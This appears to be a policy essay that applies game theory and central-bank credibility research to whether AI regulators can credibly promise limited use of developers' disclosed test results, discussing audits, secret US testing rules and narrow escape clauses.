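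The US testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, it is also on its third name, having begun as the US AI Safety Institute before the Trump administration renamed it and moved its emphasis away from safety. An institution's reputation can outlast its staff, as it has at NASA's aviation reporting system, but is harder to build while the leadership, name and purpose keep changing.

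The UK AI Security Institute has been steadier, but its relationship with developers depends partly on Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. If another government can interrupt the institute's work with developers, the institute has less reason to protect its reputation and fewer chances to earn their trust.

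A known end date is worse still, because an official who will certainly leave after ten more models has no later disclosures to protect when the tenth arrives. The developer therefore expects a breach and withholds its information about that model. Keeping the promise on the ninth model then brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier model. Barro and Gordon acknowledge that their mechanism fails in this case. An uncertain end date only lowers the discount factor, but US political appointees know roughly when a presidential term will end.

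People may not follow this backward reasoning all the way through. Barro and Gordon cite work by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts in which the public is unsure what a policymaker wants. An official who would like to break the promise may then keep it for most of a term to pass for someone who never would. That would protect developers for a while but leave them most exposed near the end of the term.

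Because there are few developers, each can follow how the others are treated, which should make it easier to respond. Within two days of the export controls on Anthropic, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). But the table assumes a response other than a letter, and no developer is known to have withheld a model because of how officials treated Anthropic.

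They might not, for several good reasons. A developer gains customers when the government restricts a competitor's model. It may also conclude that the case was exceptional because of Anthropic's quarrel with the administration. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its own model cannot easily refuse to deal with them.

A developer could instead respond by testing less thoroughly, which officials would have trouble detecting. This would harm the regulator without deterring it. To be deterred, officials must expect a breach to reduce disclosure, but if developers still attend meetings and hand over models, officials may conclude that earlier breaches did no harm. Reputation can therefore restrain a regulator only if developers notice its breaches and officials notice the resulting damage.

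### A reputation for toughness

Officials may care more about a reputation for acting quickly than one for restraint. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports Michael's account that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model. Michael said people could count on the administration to "act with urgency" if there were a real problem.

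As a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, Michael is responsible for the government's relationship with developers and for how they report incidents. So the official who most needs developers to be candid about their accidents has also been telling them how quickly the government can punish them.

A reputation for toughness is useful in some ways. If developers believe that officials will act on any serious danger, they may build stronger safeguards and repair faults sooner. Kreps and Wilson, whom Barro and Gordon cite, describe an established firm that builds such a reputation by fighting new competitors at a loss to discourage others from entering its market. A regulator may similarly restrict a model even when the restriction does little good by itself, because other developers are watching.

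The two reputations conflict when a developer discloses a bad result under a limited-use promise. If the regulator keeps the promise, it looks weak to anyone who learns of the danger. If it acts on the result, it looks tough but breaks the promise. Suppose in the game that a tough response makes every later model safer, an improvement the regulator values at 5 per model. With a discount factor of 0.9, these improvements are worth 45 in total. Together with the immediate gain of 10, a breach is worth 55, slightly more than the 54 the regulator would lose in later disclosures. The regulator therefore breaks the promise, even though it is patient and values each later disclosure more than the added safety of each later model.

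A regulator can earn both reputations if developers can tell which information it acted on. The FAA punishes pilots for violations it discovers itself but does not use their reports to NASA against them. An AI regulator could respond harshly to dangers that its own inspectors or other companies find, and to developers that lie, while keeping its promises about what developers disclose. But it would have to explain its actions publicly. The government did not publish its reasons for restricting Anthropic's models in June, so a developer that had not followed the press reports about Amazon could have thought the order was a response to Anthropic's own disclosures.

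Michael's account is more favourable to disclosure than it may appear, because if Anthropic suffered for refusing to cooperate, other developers have a reason to cooperate. But it may not reassure them about what would happen to a company that cooperated fully and had bad news to disclose.

The developer's reputation also affects whether the regulator keeps its promise. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling weaknesses had damaged the government's trust. In the game, limited use is worth 30 to the regulator because the developer repairs the fault. If the regulator expected a repair only half the time, limited use would be worth 15, the gain from a breach would rise to 25, and each later disclosure would be worth only 3. The regulator would then need a discount factor of about 0.89 to keep its promise, instead of 0.625. A developer can therefore make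 the regulator more likely to keep its promise by repairing faults quickly and letting officials see the repairs.

### Records and audits

A public record of how officials used each disclosure would make breaches easier to discover. At a minimum, it would list the purpose of the disclosure, the agencies that received it, any decisions that relied on it, and any exceptions that officials invoked. A summary could appear every year, well before the files were old enough to release, but with so few developers it would be hard to hide which one it concerned.

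Such a record would miss the breach in the earlier hypothetical, because the team that marked the model down acted from memory and never opened the file. An auditor could instead start from the decision, requiring the team to show the evidence for its rating and checking whether someone without access to the disclosure could have reached the same conclusion. American prosecutors bear a similar burden when they charge a witness who testified under immunity, though an auditor could apply a looser standard.

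An audit could deter breaches without catching every one. With a discount factor of 0.9 and only the wronged developer reacting, the regulator keeps its promise in the ordinary case if the chance of discovery is at least 0.19. If all five developers would withdraw, a chance of 0.04 is enough. Audits would also benefit honest regulators, because they could clear a regulator when a developer wrongly suspected a breach. But audits do less to address the other weaknesses of reputation. For example, when each successor has only a 0.6 chance of honouring the arrangement and one developer reacts, the official breaks the promise even if discovery is certain.

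Governments already have bodies that could audit how regulators use the information developers disclose, including the inspectors general who review how agencies handle information about cyber threats. The auditor would need clearance to read classified evaluations, and the officials it checks should not control its budget or appointment. It would also need to tell developers its conclusions, at least privately, so that they could take any breach into account when deciding what to disclose next.

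The audits now under way examine the companies. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The White House has announced no equivalent check on what officials do with developers' information. When ABC News reported on the pact in November, the White House had not even said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

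A regulator might open its records voluntarily. *Transparency and Reputation*, a model of why central banks publish their forecasts, finds that publishing exposes weak ones, but that markets may react so badly to secrecy that even weak ones publish. Bond investors can sell within minutes, but AI developers have no similarly quick and visible way to penalise a secretive regulator. The Information reported that the White House would not release its testing framework, which suggests that officials feel little pressure to be open.

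### Why trust may never begin

The theory's biggest weakness is that it allows too many outcomes. According to the folk theorem in game theory, if players are patient enough and expect to keep meeting, almost any pattern of behaviour can last, provided that each player does at least as well as it could guarantee itself alone.

In the game with a discount factor of 0.9, the developer can share and the regulator can keep its promise indefinitely. But distrust can last just as long. If the developer expects a breach, it doesn't share, so the regulator never receives a bad result and has no chance to prove the developer wrong by showing restraint. Even if a bad result did arrive, the regulator would have no reason to show restraint, because doing so would not persuade the developer to start sharing.

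Barro and Gordon face the same problem. They assume that the central bank announces the best promise it can keep and that people believe it. But they admit they have no satisfactory way to determine how long people will withhold trust after the bank breaks a promise, and different answers lead to different levels of inflation. So the theory can show that a promise is too ambitious to survive, but not that people will believe a more modest one.

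Experiments can show which outcome people tend to reach. In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) had students play a repeated version of Barro and Gordon's game for money. In each group of five, one student acted as the central bank and the others forecast inflation. The instructions described amounts of water in two containers, to keep students' opinions about inflation or unemployment from affecting their choices. After each round, the sequence had a one-in-six chance of ending, which in theory made future rounds valuable enough for reputation to produce the ideal outcome.

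In Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, reputation seldom took the place of commitment. Inflation should have averaged 40 with perfect trust and 80 with none. It averaged 45 when the central bank had to commit itself before the other players made their forecasts, and 75 when it could choose afterwards. Duffy and Heinemann call reputation "a poor substitute for commitment". Committees of three did slightly better than individuals, but only one of the eight committees came close to the ideal.

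Two variations bear on limited-use promises. In the first, the central bank could announce its intentions without being bound by them. Inflation fell only to 69, and the forecasters underestimated it by more than in the other versions. The announcements also helped less as the players gained experience. In the second, the forecasters learned after each round exactly what the central bank had chosen, and inflation averaged 79.

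That second result is discouraging for audits, but the forecasters could always see inflation, so they already had a fair idea of what the bank was doing. Developers usually have much less information about what a regulator is doing, so they would learn more from an audit. The players were also students who met for a few hours and changed roles between sequences. Officials and companies that deal with one another for years might do better.

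Duffy and Heinemann describe an earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent that turned out better. About three-quarters of the groups learned to reach the best outcome, though some later moved away from it. The central bank in that experiment could not see the forecasts before it acted, so it could not deliberately take advantage of people who trusted it. An AI regulator always knows what a developer has disclosed before deciding how to use it, so its position is more like that of the central bank in Duffy and Heinemann's own experiment.

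An experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues is closer to the developers' problem. Players acting as peasants decided how many beans to plant, and a player acting as dictator then taxed the harvest. Reputation was again an imperfect substitute for commitment, but the players did better when planting brought a higher return. By analogy, a regulator that gave developers more useful technical help in return for their results might keep their trust more easily.

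A regulator could also start with disclosures that put little at risk. In the game, a developer shares even with a regulator it fully expects to break its promise, as long as it would lose less than 40 from wider use. Such results would let the regulator show restraint before anyone trusted it, and developers could then share somewhat more sensitive ones. Each step would have to be small enough that the developer was willing to risk the loss from a breach. However, an alarming result might arrive before the regulator had built much of a record.

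## When a limited-use promise should give way

A limited-use promise is hardest for a regulator to keep when a test result is alarming, which is also when the public would most want officials to use the result. Suppose a testing centre learns that anyone can get a widely used model to disable hospital networks, and that the developer needs two months to fix it. The centre has promised to use the result only to help with the repair. If it keeps its promise and attackers strike in the sixth week, few people will praise it for keeping its word.

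### The duty to act

The patients in those hospitals never agreed to the promise. The centre and the developer can settle what they owe each other, but they cannot cancel what the centre owes the public. The centre could argue that the patients are no worse off, because without the promise it would never have heard of the flaw. That is a good reason to make the promise but a weaker reason to keep it, because the centre now knows about the flaw and could warn the hospitals. By staying silent, it would leave particular people in danger for the sake of disclosures that other developers might make later.

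Courts have sometimes sided with governments in this position. During the First World War the British government assured the Swedish owners of the *Amphitrite* that it would let the ship leave port, then refused. In 1921 an English judge held that the owners could not enforce the assurance, because a government cannot "fetter its future executive action". Lawyers have criticised the ruling as too broad, and it did not extend to ordinary commercial contracts, but it suggests that in an emergency a court might not enforce an informal promise to an AI developer.

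Developers accept part of the argument. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June export controls arbitrary but notes that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The disagreement is mostly about when and how officials may block them.

### What secrecy can hide

A regulator that has promised to keep quiet can also do nothing, or favor one company over another, without anyone outside knowing. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the unpublished US framework invites both suspicions. If officials approve a model, people may wonder whether its developer had political friends or the evaluators ignored a serious flaw, and if officials restrict one, whether its developer had political enemies.

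The framework lets officials grant valuable favours, because they help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a powerful model early. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long early access lasts, so a model could stay restricted to a small group indefinitely. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that about 100 organisations had access in August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Critics told Nolan that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

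Just Security also explains why large developers may not complain. They gain from an arrangement that keeps smaller competitors out, and they may prefer officials' discretion to a published rule if they are confident of their influence. A limited-use promise could make this worse, since the regulator and the developer are best placed to expose neglect and both may prefer to keep quiet.

Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes a similar case on behalf of Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, and cites the administration's record of retaliating against companies. None of these critics has shown that a developer bought approval or that officials ignored a danger. But outsiders would have trouble finding such evidence even if it existed, which is a large part of the critics' complaint.

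The public also has a claim to know even when nobody has behaved badly. Londoño argues that official evaluations exist to give people a second opinion on the developer's claims, and that opinion cannot reassure people who never hear it. Customers have a more practical interest. De Mooy writes that organisations using Anthropic's models discovered in June that a government decision could cut them off from an essential supplier without warning.

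Together, these objections succeed against an absolute promise of limited use, but they are weaker against one with a narrow exception and public terms.

### Secret rules and secret results

Most of the criticism in 2026 concerned secret rules rather than secret results. The rules set which models officials will examine, what they may do with the findings and when they may make an exception. The results include, for example, which instructions get past a model's safeguards. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the executive order classified the method for testing models' hacking abilities but left open whether to publish the framework itself. Keeping the rules secret was therefore a separate decision from classifying the testing method.

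A limited-use promise may require keeping results secret, but keeping the rules secret does nothing for the promise and makes a breach harder to prove. Export controls show that governments can separate the two. De Mooy recalls that for decades the US government published the key lengths at which encryption products needed a licence but kept its methods of assessing them classified. Londoño likewise accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

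One objection is that developers will stay just below any published threshold. De Mooy concedes that they can do this with limits on the computing power used in training, that better algorithms make such limits obsolete, and that further training can add dangerous abilities at little cost. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine, and would judge the danger by testing them. Developers could still game the threshold, but that would be a reason to revise it and not a reason to keep it secret.

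Decisions are harder to classify than rules or results. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and what it decided, and to give prompt notice of any restriction. Notice of a restriction does the developer little further harm, because the government has already gone beyond helping with repairs. The yearly figures are riskier because so few companies build these models. If the government reports that one model failed, reporters will soon work out which, so it would be fairer to leave a case out of the figures until the developer has finished the repair.

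### Lohmann's escape clause

Monetary economists had already looked for something between a promise that always holds and one that officials can drop at will. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposed an escape clause. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, as Rogoff had suggested, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. The banker knows that this loss is greater than what the government would gain by using that power in ordinary times, but smaller than what it would gain in an extreme crisis.

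The earlier inflation example shows how the threat works. Each point of surprise inflation is worth b to society, and Rogoff's banker sets inflation (π) at b/5. Once people have agreed their wages, the government would prefer inflation of b, so replacing the banker's choice with its own would gain it:

½ × (b − π)²

In a bad year b is 6, the banker sets inflation at 1.2, and the government would gain about 11.5 by stepping in. If it would also lose 20 by doing so, it leaves the banker alone. Suppose a severe crisis raises b to 12. The banker would like to set inflation at 2.4, but the government would then gain 46 by stepping in. The banker therefore raises inflation to about 5.7, which reduces that gain to 20 and leaves the government no reason to act.

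So the government never has to override the banker, but its power to do so changes what the banker does. In a later essay, *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), Lohmann writes that the central bank gives way "not all the time, and not all the way, but some".

For AI, a separate testing body could play the banker's role, and a minister who can order it to hand over a result could play the government's. After an extreme result, the testing body might do enough on its own that the minister needn't order anything. For example, it could persuade the developer to switch off one feature until the repair is ready. The developer would probably lose much less that way than if the minister recalled the model.

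Several countries give ministers a power of this kind over their central banks. R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence* quotes the Canadian law, which lets the finance minister give the bank a written directive "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period". No minister had issued one when the article appeared. Australia's treasurer has a similar power. Morris (2025) reports in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* that no government has used it, though prime ministers Paul Keating and John Howard threatened to, and Keating says the threat worked.

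This is what Lohmann's theory predicts. It would also happen if the procedure were so painful that governments avoided it even when they should have used it, and we cannot tell from the record which explanation is right.

### A narrow exception in the game

In the simple game, the developer gains 8 by sharing and loses 100 from wider use, and one result in five is bad. Suppose now that 5 in 100 bad results are extreme, and that wider use of these is worth 130 to the regulator instead of the 30 it gets from limited use. If the promise has an exception for extreme results alone, and the regulator otherwise keeps to it, the expected values are:

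developer: 8 − (0.2 × 0.05 × 100) = 7

regulator: 0.2 × (0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 130) = 7

Under an absolute promise, the developer's expected payoff would be 8 and the regulator's would be 6. The exception lowers the developer's expected payoff by 1, which is small enough that the developer still shares its results, and the regulator can act on the ones that matter most.

To keep the regulator from using the exception in ordinary cases, invoking it must carry a penalty for the regulator. Wider use still gains it 10 in an ordinary case and 100 in an extreme one, so any penalty between those figures will do. A penalty of 20 would lower the regulator's expected value only from 7 to 6.8. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that Lohmann's strongest results require a government to choose exactly the right penalty and exactly the right banker.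 The penalty need not be exact in this game, but only because the ordinary and extreme gains are so far apart, whereas real gains would fall at every point in between.

Even a precise exception will deter some developers from sharing bad results. A developer whose model is exceptionally good at hacking may expect half of its bad results to be extreme. It would lose 2 on average by sharing them, so it would withhold them. The regulator could offer such a developer more in return or seek a legal power to demand the results.

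### How a vague exception destroys the promise

If the exception covers any "serious risk to public safety", developers have to guess how often the regulator will invoke it. The table assumes that the regulator invokes it as often as developers expect, starting with the most extreme results, and that doing so has no downside.

| Bad results covered by the exception | Developer's expected gain from sharing | Does it share? | Regulator's expected value |
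|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Yes | 6 |
| 5 in 100 | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| 30 in 100 | 2 | Yes | 7.5 |
| 45 in 100 | −1 | No | 0 |

At first, the regulator gains a little more each time it stretches the exception by treating an ordinary result as extreme, so officials who look only at their gains so far will keep doing it. Once the developer expects the exception to cover more than 40% of bad results, it stops sharing, and the regulator loses all the benefit of that sharing. Officials may not foresee this because they do not know exactly how much the developer stands to lose.

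Even if the regulator has invoked the exception only for extreme results, developers will disclose nothing if they think the wording covers 45 in 100.

Worse, such fears can bring about the conduct developers fear. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed value but may devalue in a crisis, with some political damage to themselves. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. At the old exchange rate, those wages raise unemployment, which makes the government more willing to devalue. Obstfeld shows that the same exception, with the same political damage for using it, can lead either to the best available outcome or to one far worse than having no exception.

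An AI regulator could fall into a similar trap. If developers already distrust it and share little, it would lose few future disclosures by stretching the exception to cover the results it does receive, but doing so would confirm their distrust.

### Safeguards on the exception

The most direct safeguard is a threshold set in advance. Central bank laws word this threshold very differently. R Street quotes the British law, which requires "extreme economic circumstances", while India's government need only consider its directions to the central bank necessary in the public interest. Mihov and Sibert doubt that even the British wording is enough, since people will disagree about what is extreme and an opportunistic government will take advantage of that.

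A threshold for AI could be more exact, covering, for example, any model that breaks into a standard hospital network without human help in at least three of ten trials. But it would miss a danger that nobody foresaw. And as models improve, a line that 5 in 100 bad results cross this year might catch 50 in 100 next year, and developers would stop sharing even though the wording had not changed. A relative line, such as the "state-of-the-art" test that Axios reported in the US framework, would instead always catch the leading developers' newest models. So somebody has to keep moving the line. To stop officials from moving it to cover a result they already hold, each change should apply only to later disclosures.

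Requiring a second body's consent would help with cases that the wording leaves open. Suppose the regulator wants to invoke the exception for 50 in 100 bad results, 5 of them extreme. If the second body approves the 5 extreme cases and a third of the other 45, the exception is used for 20 in 100 and developers keep sharing. If it approves the 5 and nine-tenths of the other 45, the exception is used for 45.5 in 100 and they stop. The second body therefore has to refuse fairly often, or at least be willing to.

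In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the executive order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers they would assess. The same centres could check whether a result was extreme enough for an exception. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the officials asking for consent.

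Mihov and Sibert would avoid overrides by giving the decision to a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. Some members in their model always vote for zero inflation. Others would like to inflate, but when newly appointed they often vote for zero too, so that the public will think they are strict. They are less willing to do this when a shock is large. The committee therefore keeps inflation low in ordinary times and responds in a crisis without a minister's override. A similar panel could decide when to depart from a limited-use promise, though it could publish only its votes, not the results it was voting on.

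Going through a second body takes time, and some dangers are too urgent for that. In an emergency, US surveillance law lets the attorney general start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent before a special court has approved it, provided that the government applies to the court within seven days. The court can then stop the wiretap, but officials will still know what they heard. The court has also approved nearly all applications, though it often has the government revise them first. An emergency route for AI results would therefore need to be used rarely.

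Lohmann's clause requires that making an exception carry a penalty, and having to give written reasons can provide one. In the Australian procedure that Morris describes, if the bank and the treasurer cannot agree, the bank sends the treasurer a statement of its position. The treasurer may then recommend an order to the governor-general, who acts on the advice of ministers. If they approve, the treasurer must tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, and must put the order, the government's explanation and the bank's statement before both houses of Parliament. An AI version would name the minister who made the exception and include the testing body's objections, with technical details removed.

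Somebody also has to read the reasons and react. Lohmann thinks a commitment is only as strong as the audience that punishes officials for breaking it, and the best audience forgives a departure when the circumstances justify one. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a monetary target every year and regularly missed it. It explained why to a small group of economists, bankers and unions who understood the subject, and its reputation did not suffer.

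The pressure on an AI regulator to keep its promise would have to come from developers, outside evaluators and members of Congress with security clearance, because voters are much more likely to punish an official who kept quiet before a disaster than one who broke a promise to a technology company. De Mooy mentions a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious AI incident. A similar notice whenever officials invoked an exception to the promise would give developers, evaluators and these members of Congress a basis for judging that decision.

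Courts are often too slow to stop an emergency restriction, so a quicker form of review might help developers more. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation of any decision against them and to be able to appeal to another government authority. But an appeal comes after officials have used the result, so it mainly limits the damage from a breach rather than preventing one.

Later publication is the easiest safeguard to provide and probably the weakest by itself, since the official responsible may have left by then. De Mooy suggests strengthening it by sending the scheme back to Congress for renewal if the government repeatedly fails to report. An expiry date for each exception would protect the developer better. Canada's directives apply only for a stated period. De Mooy proposes that a model under review should go on sale when the time runs out unless officials identify a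 legal power to stop it.

The exception should also be as narrow as possible. Lohmann borrows the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break first to protect the rest of the machine. By analogy, an exception might release one result to one agency for one purpose and leave the promise in force for everything else the developer has disclosed.

Thresholds and a second body's consent deserve priority because they work before the information is passed on. The other safeguards mainly deter abuse of the exception. The exception has to be the only lawful way to use a disclosed result for a new purpose. All these safeguards would fail if an agency could use the same result under some other power, as the June executive order leaves agencies free to do.

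### Learning less in the first place

A regulator cannot misuse information it never receives, so a developer could report only whether its model had crossed a danger threshold, instead of the full results. The regulator would then hold nothing that could later lower the developer's rating with federal buyers, unless the model had crossed the threshold.

The loss of knowledge would be large. In the game, a regulator that hears only about extreme results has an expected payoff of 1.3 (0.2 × 0.05 × 130) instead of 7, because most of the benefit of disclosure comes from helping to repair ordinary faults. The developer would also go without that help. It would still report if its remaining benefits, such as goodwill, exceeded its expected loss of 1.

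Yes-or-no answers also hide trends. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, and a developer's successive models score 55, 68 and 79. The developer answers "no" three times. If the regulator had seen the scores, it would have expected the next model to cross the threshold and could have warned hospitals months ahead. With only yes-or-no answers, it would also struggle to notice that the threshold was in the wrong place, that two developers were measuring different things, or that a model had shown a danger nobody had set a threshold for.

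The regulator also couldn't easily tell whether a "no" was based on careful testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with little access, information and time produce less rigorous evaluations and can have less confidence in them. A regulator that receives only a one-word answer has almost no basis for confidence in it. It would need someone else, such as an evaluator embedded in the company, to check the tests behind a sample of the answers.

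The accountability objection is stronger against a regulator that arranged not to know about a problem. After an accident, it has to explain why it did not ask, and it cannot say that it helped with the repair, as a regulator that kept a limited-use promise at least could.

A staged arrangement would avoid some of this. The developer first reports whether its model crossed the threshold. If it did not, the detailed results stay with the outside evaluator, who passes on general lessons about faults and how to repair them. If it did, the regulator may ask the second body for the full file. Developers would then have to trust the regulator with much less information, and officials could still learn the details in an emergency. But the regulator would depend on the evaluator to notice a danger the threshold did not cover, so the evaluator would need its own right to raise an alarm.
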